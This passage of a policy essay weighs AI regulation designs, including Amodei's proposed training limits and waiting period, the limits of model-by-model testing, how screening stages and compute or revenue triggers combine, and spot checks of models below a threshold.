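Amodei's November proposal has a more usable final stage. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the government could block the training or use of a model whose capabilities pass set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Risk assessments would cover internal training and use as well as release. The developer of a highly capable model would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. For Tarn, that wait would run from around month 27 to month 29 or 30, giving testers time they would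 not otherwise have. Charlie Bullock of LawAI liked much of the essay but told readers to judge Anthropic by its lobbying. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes his complaint that the only federal bill the company had supported did none of these things.

Tests of individual models may also be less exact than the design needs. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that judging models one at a time is bound to fail, because nobody knows how to determine reliably what a model might later do. They fear that companies would continue dangerously with official approval. This is a good reason not to treat a passed test as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to skip the tests, which have found dangerous abilities in models such as GPT-6 Astra. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi worries that a company acting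 in bad faith could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without revealing much.

A layered system cannot catch dangerous models that its first filter misses, however good the later tests are. Suppose the first filter selects 80% of dangerous models, cheap tests flag 90% of those, and full evaluations identify 95% of the dangerous models flagged. The system then catches 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 68%, of dangerous models. Perfect evaluations would raise this only to 72%, while a perfect first filter would raise it to about 86%. Yet most of the effort goes into evaluations, because at that stage there is a model to study.

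How legislators combine the first triggers therefore greatly affects which models a law covers. Suppose there are 100 dangerous models, of which 80 exceed the compute threshold, 70 come from developers above the revenue threshold, and 60 meet both conditions. A law that requires both conditions covers 60 of the models, while one that accepts either covers 90. Anthropic's framework requires both, which protects small companies but misses more models. The EU's rule is closer to accepting either, because the Commission can also designate models below the compute threshold if it finds out what they can do.

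Spot checks would help show whether the threshold is in the right place. A regulator could test 30 randomly chosen models from below it each year. If three had a dangerous ability, the threshold would clearly be in the wrong place. If none did, the regulator could be fairly confident that less than about 10% of the models below the threshold were dangerous, but if there were 2,000 such models, that could still mean almost 200 dangerous ones.

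Someone choosing models by lot can only choose from those she has heard of. Suppose ten people download an open model and fine-tune it on network intrusion for $50,000. They are far below every compute threshold, have no revenue or users, and won't send their model to the NSA. The last practical chance to discover the danger was before the original developer published the weights, when testers could have tried the same fine-tuning. If the original model was also below the threshold, as Kimi K2.5 appears to be in the EU, the threshold would not have required anyone to try.
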